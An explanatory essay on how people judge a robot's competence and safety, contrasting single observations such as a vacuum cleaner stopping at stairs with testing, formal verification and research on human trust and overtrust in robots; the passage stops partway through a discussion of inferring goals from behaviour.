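# Judging a robot's competence: observed behaviour and formal verification

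## What do competence, safety and verification mean for a robot?

A robot's competence is its ability to do a kind of task across a stated range of conditions, including conditions in which nobody has yet observed it. Manufacturers, regulators and owners have to judge that ability in drones, driverless cars, factory arms, humanoids and vacuum cleaners. They rely mostly on observation, which includes trials, demonstrations and the record of robots already in use. Engineers can also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that every behaviour allowed by a model of the robot meets a written requirement. Observation and proof support different conclusions, and people often draw conclusions that neither supports.

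A visitor watches a robot vacuum cleaner cross an upstairs landing, stop a few centimetres short of the top stair, back away and carry on cleaning. From this one observation, the visitor decides that the owner can safely leave the robot upstairs alone.

Strictly, only that the robot did not fall this time. It came at the edge from one angle, at one speed, over one kind of floor, with however much dust its sensors had collected that week. (It may even have stopped for a reason unrelated to the stairs, such as a boundary the owner once drew on its map.)

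The mechanism that stops the robot is usually simple. *Why does My Robot Vacuum Fall Down the Stairs?*, a help page from the manufacturer Tapo, describes three downward-facing "cliff sensors" on the robot's underside, at the left, right and front. Such sensors typically shine infrared light at the floor and measure the reflection. The robot's response depends on its policy, which is the programmed or learned rule that maps what it senses to what it does. For a vacuum cleaner, the policy might be as short as "if any cliff sensor stops detecting the floor, brake, reverse and turn". A learned policy comes from training a neural network on data, so nobody writes out the rule by hand.

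The manufacturers are less confident than the visitor. Philips tells owners that its robot detects and avoids stairs but "in some cases, it might not detect them", and recommends against using it next to a staircase unless someone can monitor it. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, warns in a manual that very dark floors can make the cliff sensors less effective and that the robot might slide on especially slippery surfaces.

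### Performance and competence

The visitor saw performance, meaning what a robot did on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished performance from competence, and cognitive scientists use the distinction to separate a capacity from any one display of it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the gap with one student who passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the general rule that neither passing nor failing a single test proves whether a capacity is present.

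A robot is competent if it would keep succeeding across the whole range of situations that someone has in mind, whatever is going on inside it. This definition is less contentious than the usual one for people, in which competence means some inner knowledge that behaviour expresses.

That makes the range part of the definition. Suppose the vacuum cleaner falls down the stairs because dust has covered a sensor. The fall counts against a claim that it avoids stairs in ordinary homes, where many people never wipe the sensors, but not against a claim that it avoids stairs when its sensors are clean. A robot's operating conditions are the places, weather, people and tasks that a claim about it covers. *Making Stair Climbing Robots Stay Upright*, a Tech Briefs interview about a stair-cleaning robot, gives examples for a staircase: the shape of the steps, the state of their surface, obstacles and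 unexpected encounters with people, as well as the robot's own sensor errors and wheel slip.

No list of conditions is complete. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, separate the factors that designers explicitly considered from those they did not, and argue that when a design assumption fails, the chance of competent behaviour falls, "often drastically". Hardly anyone would think to list some of the unconsidered factors. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) reports that a mirror in the scene is enough to break learned robot policies. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data for robots, relays a case in which a policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then failed all 8 trials from identical starting conditions after an unrelated change to the laboratory.

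The task matters as much as the surroundings. In January 2026, Roborock's *CES 2026* (2026) announced a vacuum cleaner with legs and wheels that can climb stairs and clean them on the way. Tom's Guide's *I just watched a robot vacuum actually climb stairs* describes a robot vacuum climbing a flight in three minutes in front of a reporter in September. Stopping at the top stair is a success for the visitor's wheeled robot but a failure for a stair-climbing robot whose job is to clean the staircase.

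### Competence and safety

Safety is separate from competence because it concerns harm. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard vocabulary of machine safety, in which harm means physical injury or damage to health, and risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. The top of the staircase is a hazard chiefly because the robot, which weighs several kilograms, could fall on someone at the bottom.

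On this view, a safe robot is one whose risk stays within limits that suit the task and the people nearby. These limits vary a great deal. Pagliarani and colleagues point out, for example, that contact near a premature infant's head would need evidence specific to that infant's vulnerability. The international safety standard for home robots, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), likewise aims to eliminate risks or reduce them to "an acceptable level" when people use the robot as intended or in ways a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which surely include using it on a landing with a dark rug. The standard also states that, when it was published, there was no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on how hard a robot can hit someone before it causes pain or injury. Deciding what level of risk was acceptable was therefore partly a matter of judgement.

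A robot's competence doesn't determine whether it is safe. A stair-climbing robot that never slips is very competent, but it is dangerous if it climbs while a toddler is on the way down. A vacuum cleaner with a dead motor cleans nothing, but it is harmless unless someone trips over it. Designers can also make a robot safer in ways that make it less useful. Pagliarani and colleagues note that robots built only to avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that people can't do any meaningful work with them.

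Competence and safety do overlap. Stopping at edges is a task, and a robot's competence at it helps keep the household safe. But safety also depends on other behaviour, and the visitor did not see how the robot behaves around a sleeping cat or a trailing cable.

### What a complete claim looks like

A complete claim of competence identifies the robot, the task, the conditions and the failure rate. For the visitor's robot it might run as follows, with figures invented for illustration:

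> When cleaning a landing, this vacuum cleaner goes over the edge in fewer than one in 100,000 approaches. This claim applies to this version of its software, at speeds of up to 0.3 metres per second, on dry, light-coloured floors beside straight-edged stairs, with its sensors wiped weekly.

"It is safe" leaves out nearly all of this. At most it identifies the robot, and even that is not enough, because a software update can replace the policy without changing how the robot looks. The phrase doesn't specify the floor, the stairs, the state of the sensors or how often the robot falls. Even people who agree on the rate of falls can disagree about whether the robot is safe. If a robot reaches the edge 20 times a day and falls once in 100,000 approaches, a single household would see about one fall in 14 years, while a manufacturer with a million such robots in use would see 200 falls a day.

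Someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. For example, they must decide whether a robot has failed if one wheel hangs over the edge, or if it stops in time but then stays there until its battery dies.

Even careful claims about competence can leave something out. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving doughnut van that has to evade a motorcycle gang. They start with a broad claim, that the van can safely navigate city streets and carry heavy loads in hot, humid weather. Then they give a specific one, that on this road network it can safely avoid the gang over 80 kilometres, with 200 kilograms of doughnuts, at no more than 50 kilometres per hour, with the roadside sensors between 0 and 30 degrees Celsius. The second claim is far better, but it still uses the word "safely" where it should give a failure rate. Robotics papers tend to give a rate but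 leave out the conditions. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) observe that the field mostly measures performance by success rate alone, and they ask researchers to also report the experimental conditions and describe the failures.

Even a high success rate needs many trials to support it. According to the calculation in *Physical AI* (2026), 20 successes in 20 independent trials show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is at least 83.2%, and the visitor has only one trial.

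Pagliarani and colleagues want claims about safety to also specify the intended users, the task, the environment, the kinds of contact the robot may make, and any assumption that people have had training or wear protective equipment. In a house where a baby crawls around at the foot of the stairs, the list of users should show whether the claim covers the baby.

### Testing, formal verification and validation

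Testing means running a system in chosen situations and comparing what happens with what should happen. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a review of robot testing, adopt a definition that stresses the arithmetic of it: testers pick a finite set of cases from a domain of possible cases that is usually infinite. In their account each test case has four parts, and a staircase test would fill them in like this:

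- The precondition is a robot one metre from the edge, on a dry oak floor, with clean sensors and a full battery.
- The input is a command to clean the landing.
- The expected outcome is that all the wheels stay on the landing.
- The postcondition is a robot still at work, with a log entry showing that a cliff sensor triggered the stop.

The visitor had no such record, and in particular no log to show why the robot stopped.

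Formal verification needs a specification and a model. A specification is a precise written statement of what the robot must or must not do. Chur and colleagues list sample requirements for a restaurant robot, and some are closer to being precise than others. "The robot shall not exceed the maximum safety velocity of 0.8 m/s" is nearly ready for a mathematician. "The robot shall not crash into people" still needs someone to define a crash. A model, in this setting, is a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings. (Many people now call a trained neural network a "model"; here the word always means the description about which engineers prove things.)

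A small proof about the staircase fits in a paragraph. Let the specification be that the wheels never pass the edge. In the model, the robot drives straight towards the stairs at some speed v of at most 0.3 metres per second. Its front sensor sits 6 centimetres ahead of its wheels and registers the drop the instant it passes over the edge. The brakes act after a delay t of 0.05 seconds and then slow the robot at a rate a of 1.5 metres per second squared. From the moment the sensor registers the drop, the robot travels a distance

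d = vt + v²/2a

before it stops. At top speed that comes to 1.5 centimetres during the delay and 3 centimetres of braking, or 4.5 centimetres in all. Lower speeds give shorter distances, because both terms shrink with v. So at every permitted speed, and from every starting point far enough back for the sensor to cross the edge first, the wheels stop at least 1.5 centimetres short.

Larger models have to be checked by software. The most common technique is model checking, in which a program works through the states a model can reach and either confirms that the model meets the specification or returns a counterexample. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) found it in 130 of the 181 papers they surveyed for *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*. In *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, the computer scientist Clare Dixon describes its use on a home assistant called Care-O-bot, whose high-level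 decisions came from 31 prioritised behaviours. The model had 130,593 reachable states. One requirement was that if the fridge door had been left open and nobody had been alerted, the robot would eventually go to the living room and announce it. The checker took about 11 seconds to show that this was false. It confirmed a weaker version that applied only once the alert behaviour had already reached the front of the schedule. The model left out the person and most of the timing.

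The fridge requirement and the staircase requirement have different logical forms. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the wheels passing the edge. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot announcing the open door or returning to its charging dock. A single bad event violates a safety property. Violations of a liveness property are harder to detect, because a robot that has sat at the top of the stairs for an hour might still return to its dock, so engineers often add a deadline. Specifications generally need both kinds of property, because a robot that never leaves its dock satisfies the staircase requirement but does no useful work.

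The term "safety property" can mislead because it describes the form of a requirement, not whether anyone's health depends on it. "Never vacuum before eight in the morning" is a safety property. "Eventually remind the patient to take the medicine" is a liveness property, even though someone could come to harm if it fails.

Validation means checking that the specification matches what people need and that the model matches the world. For the staircase, an engineer might measure whether the robot slows at 1.5 metres per second squared on the polished wood of the actual landing. The engineer might also ask the family what they want and learn that they mind just as much about the robot nudging toys over the edge, which the specification doesn't cover. Dixon explains the difference with an old pair of questions: "Are we building the system right?" for verification, and "Are we building the right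 system?" for validation. In that usage, verification includes simulations and physical tests as well as proofs, so a manufacturer who describes a robot as "verified" may not have proved anything about it.

Testing and casual watching both show how the real robot behaves on its real floor, dust included, in some of the situations it will meet. The stopping-distance proof covers every approach at up to 0.3 metres per second, but its model assumes that the floor always grips and the sensor always responds.

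## What do people conclude from watching a robot?

The visitor on the landing saw a robot vacuum cleaner stop once and concluded that the owner could leave it upstairs alone. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, thinks people reason this way about machines because it works so well when they judge other people. Experiments partly support this. People do judge a robot's general competence from one performance, but they also rate robots lower after one mistake, and what they say about a robot poorly predicts whether they will follow it.

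### Brooks's argument

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) noted that chess programs running on laptops already outranked every human player, yet couldn't explain why a type of move was good and could teach a student only by serving as a sparring partner. A person who plays that well can usually explain and teach. Brooks also described software that correctly labelled a photo as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that would never mistake a collage of baby parts for a baby, but Brooks argued that the software of the time might, and that it would be useless for telling a robot where to hold a baby's bottle.

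When people hear that a robot has done some task, they mistakenly credit it with the competence that a person doing the same task would have, Brooks wrote in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). He traced the mistake to how we judge people every day. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we assume she can also tell us how to pay on the bus. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee can presumably also say how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old can play.

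In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks's first law is that observers who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence "in areas that seem related", and the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". His second law adds another source of error, because a person is often making up for the machine's failings. When a Roomba gets into trouble, for example, its owner picks it up by the handle and moves it. A visitor who arrives afterwards sees the robot cleaning the floor but doesn't see the owner's help.

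The habit works for people because their abilities tend to come together. The stranger knows the streets because she lives there, and living there has also taught her about the buses. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Physical abilities also share causes. A guest who stops at the top of a dim staircase uses the same eyes that would notice a sleeping cat, and acts on the same wish not to hurt anything. The vacuum cleaner stops because its cliff sensor no longer detects the floor. That sensor will never detect the cat, and whether the robot can detect it another way depends on what else the manufacturer installed.

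Some of Brooks's examples are outdated, since AI systems that label photographs can now answer all his Frisbee questions. This counts against his claim that machine competence is always very narrow. But people still can't safely infer a machine's other abilities from the one they observe, because abilities that come together in a person come together in a machine only if someone built or trained it that way. Newer systems may make this mistake easier, because a robot can now talk like an expert and still have trouble handling a cup.

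### What moves an observer's estimate

Brooks offered examples rather than experiments. Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015), in *Perceived Robot Capability*, came close to testing his claim directly. They showed people online videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal from a kitchen while an actor washed dishes nearby. The robot dropped the meal in half of the eight versions. Depending on the version, it warned the actor that it was about to move backwards, chatted about a basketball game, did both or stayed silent. Each of the 186 people in the analysis watched two versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how capable each robot was of 14 physical jobs, including laundry, lawn work and child care.

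Robots that delivered the meal scored 5.30 on average, and robots that dropped it scored 4.04. Delivering or dropping one ready meal therefore changed the average for a long list of household jobs by more than a point, though the averages don't show whether viewers became more willing to trust the robot with childcare or only with jobs like taking out the rubbish. Speech had a smaller effect, with 4.74 for robots that talked and 4.35 for silent ones, but it is better evidence that viewers made a mistake. A robot's remarks about basketball are no evidence of what its arm can do, and the arm was the same in every video, whereas carrying a meal is at least some evidence about carrying other things.

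Small talk also made a robot's score depend more on whether it delivered the meal. The chatty robot scored higher than the one that gave warnings when the meal was delivered (5.59 against 5.18), but lower when it was dropped (3.93 against 4.14). Viewers commented that the chatty robot's failure to acknowledge the dropped meal seemed at odds with its humanlike conversation, whereas the other robot's warnings had "revealed its limitations".

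The same researchers tested movement with a smaller group. They doubled the robot's speed, cutting its time from 2.3 minutes to 1.15, and the average rating rose only from 3.66 to 4.00. Cha and colleagues interpret this as observers failing to credit a real improvement. That seems harsh on the observers, one of whom objected that the robot's speed had no bearing on whether it could do other tasks, which is the caution Brooks recommends. The study also ended up with only 14 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect.

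People who watch a live robot are fairly selective about which other tasks they trust it to do. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) had 32 people watch a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, either pick up household objects or drive around a mock apartment. In a separate part of the study, people sat in a simulated driverless car that parked or drove through junctions. Each person saw the robot either succeed at two tasks or fail at both, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to do three others.

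After people watched the household robot do a task, their trust in it for that task differed by 0.28 points from their trust in it for another task of the same kind, and by 1.78 points from their trust in it for a task of a different kind. Someone who had seen it grasp a bottle expected it to manage a can of crisps but was less sure that it could follow a person across a room. Difficulty also mattered. After the car succeeded at a manoeuvre, people's trust rating for that manoeuvre differed by 1.25 points from their ratings for easier ones and by 2.43 points from their ratings for harder ones. Trust still shifted somewhat for tasks of a different kind, even though the demonstration offered little evidence about them.

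This is much more careful than Brooks's law suggests, but people are judging similarity by what a task is like for a person. A person can pick up a clear plastic bottle in practically the same way as an opaque one. Many robots locate objects with depth cameras, which often fail on transparent plastic, so the clear bottle can be much harder for them. Soh and colleagues also scripted every success and failure in advance, so their study shows how trust spreads but not whether it spread too far.

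Outside the laboratory, people may draw broad conclusions about what a robot can do. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, mention a survey about robotic exoskeletons, powered frames that help children with impaired mobility. The children's average age was under nine, and most of the parents expected them to use the device for running, jumping or climbing.

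Observers also bring expectations with them. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, asked 75 people to estimate lengths on a screen. After each estimate, participants saw a partner's answer and could shift their own towards it. One third believed the partner was a person, one third a computer, and one third a humanoid robot called iCub, which they had met beforehand. One algorithm actually produced all the answers. Participants shifted further when they believed the answers came from the robot. This difference was largest at the start and shrank as they saw more answers, although they never learned how accurate their partner was. Meeting iCub may have contributed to the difference, since the other groups did not meet their partners.

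### Saying and relying

Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish trust, which belongs to a person, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the robot. Trust itself needs dividing into what people say about a robot and whether they rely on it, because the two can differ. Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its competence warrants, so researchers can't establish it from a questionnaire without evidence of what people do.

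In the best-known experiment on overtrust, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had volunteers follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some of them the robot, which a hidden researcher was steering, first went into the wrong room and circled it twice. Once the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they found the robot lit with red LEDs and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 participants in the main comparison followed it, including the half who had seen it go into the wrong room minutes earlier.

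*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) reports a study of whether 42 volunteers would follow a robot's directions in an emergency. An experimenter told several of them that the robot had broken down, but they followed it anyway. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some went where it pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

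The people who had seen poor guidance relied on the robot despite its performance, probably because of its label and the alarm. They weren't generalising from a good performance, so this isn't a case of the habit that Brooks describes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as writing that participants seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot". The researchers also suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Following it wasn't obviously foolish, since it was pointing to a real exit, and a person who sees smoke in the corridor might reasonably suppose that an emergency robot has information about the fire. The case of the dark, blocked room is more worrying.

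Members of the same team got different results in simulations. Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found a significant loss of trust after a robot failed once at guiding people. Wagner and colleagues describe online experiments in which people could choose a robot guide for a simulated maze and then choose again for a second round. Some were offered a dollar for getting out quickly. After bad guidance, these people said they had lost trust, but the share who followed the robot fell by only 30%. According to their comments, many kept following because they thought a poor guide was better than none. Other participants were told that their character would survive only by reaching the exit in time. Among them, following fell by 50%, roughly in line with the trust they reported.

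People facing an imaginary fire were warier of a robot that had failed, but people facing realistic smoke apparently were not. The number of alternatives people could see may explain some of the difference. Wagner and colleagues warn that an onlooker may read a decision as trust when the person felt there was no other option. They also suspect that some people report trusting a robot because they have just followed it. Those people's questionnaire answers would then partly reflect the behaviour they are meant to explain.

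Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) found the same gap between how people rated a robot and whether they complied with it, but without an emergency. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, they introduced 40 people to a home companion robot in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. The robot either worked properly or was visibly faulty. It then asked people to do odd things, such as throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice into a plant pot. The faults lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but made little difference to whether they complied. In all, 27 of the 40 poured the juice.

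The University of Hertfordshire's press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* overstates this by describing most people as "blindly" following a robot. Salem and colleagues found that people's willingness to comply depended on the kind of request, including whether its effects could be undone. It is also doubtful that pouring juice on a plant shows reliance on a robot's competence. A guest in a research house might do it out of politeness or curiosity, or because the experimenters evidently wanted to see what would happen.

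People are much less likely to obey a robot on the street. Robohub's *In automation we trust* describes a thesis project by Serena Booth, who stationed a robot outside a student residence and had it ask passers-by to let it in. People on their own let it in during 19% of trials, and groups did in 71%. Since the robot was the same each time, being in a group seems to have influenced people more than anything the robot had shown it could do.

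*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied a family healthcare robot that contradicts a person's memory. Many participants were likely to follow the robot's recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction, whether it communicated with low or high transparency. The researchers suggest mental laziness as one cause, because accepting an instruction takes less effort than working out whether it is wrong.

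### Marking a robot down

The opposite error is to write off a capable robot after one clumsy act. Ratings do fall after a failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles, in which flat pieces fill a silhouette, with a real one-armed robot called TIAGo. After a faultless first puzzle, people gave it an average rating of 6.66 out of 7 for being reliable, consistent, competent and skilled. In the second puzzle, the researchers made it fail once by freezing for 15 seconds, misplacing a piece or failing to close its gripper. The average dropped to 5.69 and was still about the same after two more failures.

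That seems fair. TIAGo was responsible for four pieces in each puzzle, so by then people had seen roughly one problem in eight placements, and 5.69 is still a good score.

After a failure, TIAGo either carried on in silence, played a vague apology and left the person to fix any problem, or named the mistake and, if it had misplaced or dropped a piece, corrected that too. When it had misplaced or dropped a piece, both spoken responses earned more trust than silence, which makes sense because a robot that detects its own errors is more useful. But Tabatabaei and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the vague apology and the repair, though a study of this size could have missed a modest one. Still, as with the talk of basketball, what people heard seems to have influenced them a lot compared with what the arm did.

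In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a real robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. The participants could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they thought it was about to fail. Each person watched 64 attempts. For half of them the arm's planned path would succeed 75% of the time, and for the other half 25%. People missed more errors when supervising the worse arm, although the researchers had expected them to trust the better arm too much and miss its errors.

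| | Better arm | Worse arm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that would have succeeded | 48 of 64 | 16 of 64 |
| Good attempts that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Bad attempts that people failed to correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Wrong decisions per person, from the rates above | about 5 | about 6 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and intervene at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Consistent with this, people generally stepped in earlier with the better arm, except when its movements disguised where it was heading. Tiredness is another possible explanation, because supervising the worse arm meant pushing it about 40 times. But people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against tiredness.

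The bottom row of the table shows that people made about as many wrong decisions with one arm as with the other, which makes the finding less dramatic. Most of their errors were of whichever kind they had more chances to make. The rates still differ, but the number of needless corrections varied so much between people that a few who intervened often could account for much of the gap. A needless correction also doesn't show that someone thought the arm incompetent. Participants believed that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, so a correction had little downside and might have increased their earnings. Even the better arm failed a quarter of the time, so it was competent only in comparison with the other.

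These results fit a weaker version of Brooks's law. Brooks says that people's estimates of a robot's competence are usually far too high, but few of the experiments compare those estimates with a measured success rate, so they can't show how often that is true. They do show that talk, labels and company affect how people rate or treat a robot when its abilities stay the same. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) found, using simulated choices, that decisions to hand over control also depend on what people think a robot intends.

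### Longer acquaintance

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who had just met the robot. The tangram session lasted half an hour, and most of the volunteers in the evacuation study were students. The robots in these studies couldn't seriously hurt anyone, and people may be more careful with a robot that could.

Longer studies suggest that people do learn how a robot tends to behave. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research in which professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate it. Logistics staff also came to trust an imperfect planning system once they could predict its suggestions and adjust them. Someone who has owned a robot vacuum for a year probably knows which rug jams it.

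But the same review includes a study in which people's trust in NAO, a small humanoid, grew over several sessions while its error rate stayed constant. They may have started out too wary and adjusted as they saw how well it performed, or they may have got used to the errors. To tell which, someone would have to compare what people let the robot do with how often it fails at those tasks.

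## Does avoiding danger show that a robot is competent?

The visitor who watched the robot vacuum cleaner stop at the top of the stairs might set out the reasoning like this:

1. The robot avoided the edge.
2. A robot that was competent to clean the landing would have avoided the edge.
3. So this robot is competent to clean the landing.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. By the same reasoning, a quiet toddler must be asleep, because a sleeping toddler would be quiet.

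The stop could still be good evidence. That depends on how often a robot that was *not* competent would have stopped too. Statisticians compare the two cases with a likelihood ratio:

probability of stopping if competent ÷ probability of stopping if not competent

A competent robot nearly always stops, so the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how often incompetent robots stop too. If 1 in 100 incompetent robots would have stopped, the stop favours competence by about 100 to 1. If 90 in 100 would have stopped, it favours competence by only about 1.1 to 1, and the visitor has learned almost nothing.

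To reach a conclusion, the visitor has to multiply this ratio by their prior odds. Those may be high, because a company whose vacuum cleaners regularly fell downstairs would soon get complaints. But that confidence comes from the manufacturer's testing and other customers' experience, and watching a vacuum cleaner stop once may add very little to it.

### Other reasons to stop at the stairs

An incompetent robot might avoid a cliff by luck. If its cliff sensors are dead and it changes direction at random, it may happen to turn just before the edge.

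The owner may have drawn a boundary on the robot's map, which works until someone carries the robot to a different floor or the robot loses track of where it is. Or a person may be steering the robot, or watching through its camera, ready to stop it, in which case the visitor has seen that person's competence.

A fixed reflex is a different sort of alternative explanation, because it doesn't rule out competence. If a robot reverses whenever a cliff sensor stops detecting the floor, and this works on every staircase in the stated conditions, then the robot is competent at stopping at stairs, however simple the mechanism. The reflex only undermines the broader conclusions that Brooks thinks people jump to, such as that the robot will also stop for a sleeping cat.

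Finally, the robot may be risk-averse, meaning it prefers the option less likely to fail. A robot that retreats from every dark rug, door threshold and shadow will also retreat from the stairs, so it never falls, but it leaves most of the landing dirty.

Watching a robot for longer helps rule out luck, but it helps much less with the other explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a competent robot always stops, one in five incompetent robots is so risk-averse that it also always stops, and the rest stop half the time by luck. After one stop, the likelihood ratio in favour of competence is 1 to 0.6, or about 1.7 to 1. After ten stops, luck is a very poor explanation, but the ratio is still just under 5 to 1. More stops can never raise it above 5 to 1, because the risk-averse robots would have stopped every time as well.

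### A drone that looked more capable than it was

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Yaqi Xie and colleagues tested whether people can tell how capable a robot is from how much risk it takes. They recruited 400 people online to play a game with a simulated drone that searched for targets by taking photographs. In each of five searches, the drone could go to either of two places with different weather and numbers of targets. Participants predicted where it would go and whether it would succeed. Then they either let it decide or gave up three points to direct it themselves. After seeing the result, they rated the drone's ability, its willingness to take risks and their trust in it.

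Each participant saw only one drone, which was either capable or incapable. Its chance of success depended on the weather:

| Weather | Capable drone | Incapable drone |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 66% |
| Rain | 83% | 0% |
| Thunderstorm | 66% | 0% |

Each drone was also either risk-taking or risk-averse. The researchers controlled this with a formula that economists use, in which an outcome o has the value

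U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α

and the drone picks the place with the highest value on average. For the risk-averse drone they set α to 0.8, so extra targets soon stop counting for much. If each target counts as one unit, two targets are worth 1.00 and five are worth only 1.23. For the risk-taker they set α to −0.2, which makes two targets worth 2.46 and five worth 8.59. Suppose a capable drone can have two targets in clear weather or five in a thunderstorm, where it succeeds 66% of the time. If it is risk-averse it takes the two (1.00 against 0.81), and if it is a risk-taker it flies into the storm (5.67 against 2.46).

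Half of the participants believed that a robot was choosing where to go, and the other half believed that another player was. But software made the choices in both cases.

On average, people noticed both differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capable drones 0.52 for ability and the incapable ones 0.29. They rated the risk-taking drones 0.66 for risk-taking and the risk-averse ones 0.42. At the end, each participant chose one of four descriptions of the drone. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for people who believed they had played with a robot, and the second is for those who believed it was a person.

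| Actual drone | "Highly capable", takes risks | "Highly capable", conservative | "Not very capable", takes risks | "Not very capable", conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, risk-taking | 65% / 75% | 20% / 15% | 15% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| Capable, risk-averse | 25% / 17.5% | 57.5% / 72.5% | 7.5% / 5% | 10% / 5% |
| Incapable, risk-taking | 12.5% / 27.5% | 7.5% / 2.5% | 70% / 65% | 10% / 5% |
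| Incapable, risk-averse | 10% / 10% | 22.5% / 52.5% | 15% / 12.5% | 52.5% / 25% |

People made their worst mistakes about the incapable, risk-averse drone. Among those who believed it was a robot, 22.5% called it capable and conservative, compared with 52.5% of those who believed a person was in charge. Only 25% of the latter group chose the correct description, the rate expected from guessing.

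Risk aversion improved the reputation of the incapable drone but made almost no difference for the capable drones. In the robot group, 20% of people called the incapable risk-taking drone capable, compared with 32.5% for the incapable risk-averse one. In the other group, the share rose from 30% to 62.5%. These percentages combine the table's two "highly capable" columns. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests small groups of about 40 people per row.

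Xie and colleagues suggest two reasons for the confusion. Participants had no second drone to compare with theirs, and the risk-averse drone succeeded more often because it chose safer places. Neither reason explains why believing the player was human made the confusion worse. Perhaps staying out of a storm looks like good judgement in a person.

The mistake would matter in use. A rise of 10 points out of 100 in a drone's rated ability went with a rise of about 4 points in trust. People also carried their opinion of the drone over to a new task, making maps, in which both places had the same weather. There, an incapable drone could no longer avoid the rain by going to the other place. (The researchers didn't show participants how the mapping turned out.)

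The mistake is easy to make because even an incapable drone succeeds in clear weather with probability 0.66. It succeeds three times in a row with probability 0.66³, or about 0.29, while a capable drone always does. Three successes are therefore only about 3.5 times as likely if the drone is capable. After seeing them, someone who began with even odds should be 78% sure that the drone is capable, and someone who began by thinking that one drone in ten is capable should be 28% sure. Even five successes out of five would be only 8 times as likely from a capable drone.

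One success in the rain shows that a drone is capable, because a capable drone succeeds there 83% of the time and an incapable one never does. No real drone fails every time, but if the incapable one succeeded in one rainy search in 20, a single success would still favour capability by about 17 to 1. That is much stronger evidence than five successes in clear weather. A risk-averse drone goes to clear weather whenever it can, so observers rarely see the rainy flights that would best show whether it is capable.

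A drone may avoid rain because it is risk-averse or because it can't search successfully in rain. If an incapable drone chose between places using its own true success rates, it would always choose clear weather over rain, even with the risk-taker's α, because a search that always fails is worth nothing. The drones in the experiment can't have chosen this way, since most people could tell the two incapable ones apart.

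### Separating goals from skill

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies equally to people watching a robot.

They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, and represents the agent's goals. A planner p turns those scores into a policy π, and represents its skill, including any systematic mistakes:

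p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. This theorem has a one-line proof, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. A complete record of everything the agent does, or would do, is therefore compatible with any goal.

For the vacuum cleaner, all of these descriptions fit:

- Its goal is to stay on the landing, and it is good at choosing actions that achieve this.
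- Its goal is to reach the bottom of the stairs as fast as possible, and it always chooses the worst possible action for that goal.
- It has no goal, and it just follows its cliff-sensor reflex.

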